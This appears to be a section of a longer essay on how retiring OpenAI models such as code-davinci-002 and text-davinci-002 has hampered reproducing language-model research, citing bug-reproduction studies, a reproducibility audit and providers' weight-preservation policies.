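In *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction*, Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2023) found that their program for reproducing software bugs worked much less well with a newer snapshot of gpt-3.5-turbo. The program gives a model a bug report and asks for a test that triggers the bug, then runs the model's answers and keeps the promising ones. With the same prompt and ten attempts per bug, it reproduced 164 bugs from a standard collection using gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, but only 72 using the next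 snapshot, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613.

The newer snapshot wrote whole test files where the older one wrote a single test, and the program could not process them. After Kang and colleagues moved their examples to another part of the prompt and stressed that they wanted a single test, the newer snapshot reproduced 168 bugs. Kang and colleagues concluded that it was hard to say from their data that ChatGPT had become worse, and that anyone who builds on it has to expect its behaviour to change. Because both snapshots were still available, they could compare them and find the reason. Researchers who had used only the undated name would have seen their result fall by more than half without changing anything.

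OpenAI planned a more drastic substitution for its oldest names, ada, babbage, curie and davinci. In July 2023 it announced, in *GPT-4 API general availability*, that programs using them would switch automatically to new models on 4 January 2024, with ada and babbage both leading to babbage-002, and curie and davinci to davinci-002. A script from 2022 that measured how a skill grows across the four sizes would then have tested two models twice each and found no growth between ada and babbage. An error message would have done less harm, because the user would have known that the old models were gone. OpenAI's later list of retired models gives the four as shut down on 4 January 2024, so the switch may not have lasted or may not have happened as planned.

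### The end of code-davinci-002 and the text-davinci models

OpenAI first withdrew code-davinci-002, the base model for text-davinci-002. The company's list of retirements, *Deprecations*, has an entry dated 20 March 2023 that gives a shutdown date of 23 March for code-davinci-002 and three other Codex models.

Researchers objected on social media that comparing prompting techniques requires a model that stays fixed. Others agreed that archiving and citation were a concern but warned against investing too much in the behaviour of particular models while the best ones keep changing. One expected text-davinci-003 to be a fairly close replacement. People in the discussion also shared OpenAI's application form for researcher access. Kang and colleagues described code-davinci-002 in 2023 as inaccessible to the public. OpenAI lists it again, this time without a price, among the models it shut down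 on 4 January 2024, so some approved users probably kept access until then.

The withdrawal of code-davinci-002 was the more damaging one for research into what had narrowed text-davinci-002. OpenAI had named code-davinci-002 as the base model only at the end of November 2022, so outsiders without special access had less than four months in which they both knew the right comparison and could make it. The Conjecture team's re-test, which first used davinci by mistake, dates from the month of the shutdown. For nine months after the shutdown, OpenAI still sold text-davinci-002 but not its base model.

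| Models | Notice | Shutdown | Replacement that OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 20 March 2023 | 23 March 2023; listed again for 4 January 2024 | gpt-4o; in the second entry, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct |
| ada, babbage, curie, davinci | 6 July 2023 | 4 January 2024 | babbage-002, davinci-002 |
| text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 | 6 July 2023 | 4 January 2024 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct |
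| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, babbage-002, davinci-002 | 26 September 2025 | 28 September 2026 | gpt-5.4-mini or gpt-5-mini |

OpenAI's recommended replacements were of little use for repeating an experiment, though they may have suited customers. It offered gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in place of the FeedME models and even code-davinci-002, a base model with no instruction training. Yet it described gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as "trained similarly to text-davinci-003", which suggests it was trained with PPO. OpenAI later set a shutdown date for the replacements as well. Researchers who had fine-tuned one of the original GPT-3 models lost their versions in January 2024, because those versions depended on the old service.

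Some customers could use the models for a few more months on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists 14 June 2024 as the end date for text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and code-davinci-002, but only for customers who had set them up before 6 July 2023.

After OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003, Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich could no longer repeat one of their own studies, Sarkar recounts. They could still show its data and code but could not submit the prompts again. In *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history* (2024), they ask developers and policymakers for ways of retiring models that respect a company's reasonable interest in restricting old ones and still allow research across versions. The forum essay *AI model history is being lost* describes their paper as the only notable discussion of the problem its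 writer knew of.

The withdrawal of code-davinci-002 made the results in Kang and colleagues' earlier paper hard to reproduce, so they tested their method on 15 models, 11 of them open. The evaluation took more than eight months of GPU time. With ten attempts per bug, the best open model, StarCoder, reproduced 125 bugs, compared with 173 for code-davinci-002. Other researchers can download the open models to check that the method works, but they can no longer easily check code-davinci-002's exact score.

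### What auditors found

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examines how often such results can still be repeated. The team collected 85 papers with language-model experiments from two 2024 software engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five were complete enough to run. The team repeated each up to 30 times, or until it had spent about $500. It partly reproduced two and could not reproduce the other three.

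The range in the table below is the one into which 95% of the repeated results should fall.

| Task | Published result | Range in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Translating programs from Python, share correct | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% |
| Translating programs from Go, share correct | 85.5% | 50.1–54.5% |
| Summarizing PHP code, quality score | 19.99 | 16.6–17.0 |
| Detecting security flaws, accuracy with one prompt | 51.8% | 50.3–53.8% |
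| Parsing one set of system logs, similarity score | 0.953 | 0.952–0.953 |

The reasons for the failures are uncertain. The translation study had named its model only as GPT-4, so the auditors had to choose a version. They also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs. A shortfall of about 28 points could come from the model, the software or an error in the original study. The auditors did not ask the original researchers for help, because they wanted to know whether outsiders could repeat the work alone.

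The PHP figure comes from a study that ran most of its experiments on code-davinci-002, and nobody could repeat those experiments. The auditors could test only its comparison on gpt-3.5-turbo, and the study had not said which version it used. On the version the auditors chose, the study's method still slightly beat the simpler baseline for Java but did worse than it for Python and PHP.

Of the 18 studies that had looked usable, retired models affected five, missing files six and unrecorded software versions six. Among all 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, 15 provided too little to recover, and eight did not name the model. Researchers' incomplete records were thus a bigger obstacle than OpenAI's withdrawals. But researchers can still supply missing files they have kept, whereas only OpenAI can bring back a retired model. The audit can no longer be repeated in full, because OpenAI's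 shutdown date for gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, two of the versions used in the reruns, was 23 October 2026.

Sarkar took the study's measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. On 17 August, Sarkar sent requests to all 15 models named in the study and found that the service had retired ten of them, on two dates in June and July. The retired models included four of the eight in the main ranking, among them the one in second place.

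These were open models, so someone with enough hardware could in principle still run them, although Sarkar could not verify that the service had used exactly the same weights. The ranking was also unstable for reasons unrelated to withdrawal. When Sarkar resampled the prompts, the least consistent model stayed last in 99% of the samples, but each of the top two kept its place in only 68%.

### Does careful recording solve the problem?

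Researchers who use closed models can reply that their work remains useful if they record the version, the dates and the raw outputs. The implicature study by Ruis and colleagues supports them. The team ran the test without examples ten times through each API. The results for text-davinci-002 varied little, and the team judged the variation in general too small to affect their conclusions. Neither random sampling nor a silent change to the models did noticeable harm during the study. The team also published the exact times of their requests, so readers can tell which months the scores describe.

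Raw outputs are even more useful. Sarkar had saved 293 of them and could recompute several analyses after the models were gone. Sarkar wrote that with only summary tables, half of the paper would have been unfalsifiable. If janus's successors had saved every log-probability that the API returned for text-davinci-002, anyone could still calculate bounds on its entropy for those prompts. But saved outputs cover only the prompts that people ran while the model was available. Measuring how often text-davinci-002 would return to its usual ending after a new edit would take new samples.

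Michaelov and colleagues sort research by its goal. A closed model is good enough for an existence proof, which needs only one example, and for proposing solutions that people can check independently. They consider closed models adequate only in principle for measuring a model's performance, comparing models or explaining behaviour from the outside, until providers solve certain problems. These include versioning, since the same label may refer to different models, and credit assignment, since hidden instructions and filters may produce behaviour that a researcher attributes to the language model. A closed model is no use for studying a model's internal workings.

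Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to report the approximate version and the date of each experiment, but they claim only a limited benefit, which is that it helps a reader recognize when *not* to expect the same behaviour. To support firmer conclusions, a provider would have to let users pick an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable time and give trustworthy assurances of both. They knew of no provider that did this.

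Angermeir and colleagues quoted OpenAI's promise that "we won't make changes that impact the outputs" of a dated snapshot, and pointed out that nobody had shown how well it holds. Hourly checks by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues later flagged no change on OpenAI's endpoints, which supports the promise for the months they covered. Angermeir and colleagues found no sign that studies with a fixed version were easier to reproduce, but with five studies they could hardly have detected a benefit.

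Open weights would solve the versioning problem, because researchers could keep a copy of the model they studied. They would not have prevented the 2022 mistake, because janus would not have learned from a copy of text-davinci-002 that OpenAI had trained it with FeedME.

### Three findings on text-davinci-002

How much of a finding still stands depends on what the researchers claimed and recorded. The disclosure and the shutdown affected three findings relevant to alignment in different ways.

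janus's account of text-davinci-002's narrow, overconfident outputs still holds for the prompts that janus and the commenters tried. OpenAI's disclosure of how the model was trained ruled out RLHF as the explanation. The size of the effect on the bugs question and the lawyer story is uncertain, because janus did not report a comparison with the true base model.

The attractor finding, that the model returned to its earlier ending after an edit, still shows that a model with instruction training can behave this way. janus's interpretation of it as a sign of reinforcement learning no longer holds. No one can now establish how common the behavior was in text-davinci-002.

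**Understanding what people imply.** Ruis and colleagues argued that an assistant must grasp what a speaker means in context to be helpful, and that the usual alignment tests do not measure this. Their finding has held up best. They had said from the start that OpenAI's method was unknown, so the disclosure did not overturn their account of it.

The revised paper also claims that fine-tuning on tasks with an individual instruction for each example improves this kind of understanding. It acknowledges that OpenAI's secrecy prevented certainty, and supports the claim with two models from another company, Cohere, that it says differ only in this fine-tuning. With five examples in the prompt, the base model scored 65.1% and the fine-tuned one 75.4%. Without examples, they scored 58.5% and 60.2%, a gap smaller than the variation between prompt wordings. The claim therefore no longer depends on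 text-davinci-002, but it does depend on Cohere's description of its own models.

### What developers preserve and disclose now

OpenAI gives much more warning today than it gave users of code-davinci-002. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized variants, though previews may get only two weeks. It emails customers who use a model it plans to retire, and the API can return a shutdown date with the model's record. Some customers may be able to arrange with the sales team to buy dedicated capacity that keeps a retired model running.

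OpenAI does not always give as much notice as its policy promises. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 three months later, on 14 January 2027, and did not say why it had shortened the notice period. It also plans to close its Evals platform, where customers can store and run tests of models, on 30 November 2026. Researchers whose only records are there will need to copy them before then.

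Anthropic has committed to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also write a report on each model when it retires it. The commitment does not give outsiders access to the models, but it keeps later access possible. OpenAI's published retirement policy contains no comparable commitment, so it is unknown whether the weights of text-davinci-002 still exist.

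Anthropic says it doesn't keep every model available because cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. In the forum discussion *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a commenter doubted that keeping old models available had to be expensive. The commenter expected most of the cost to come from serving millions of users, so running an old model once a month should take negligible computing power, unless setting up its software each time is difficult. Occasional access would often be enough for research. With one day's access to both text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002, someone could repeat janus's prompts against the correct base model.

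Developers have made less progress in disclosing how they train their models. OpenAI's retirement list gives each model's name, dates and suggested replacement, and the company has removed the index that once gave training methods. Kang and colleagues noted that OpenAI did not even publish the size of GPT-4. Michaelov and colleagues wrote in 2026 that very little is known about the design and training of GPT, Gemini or Claude.
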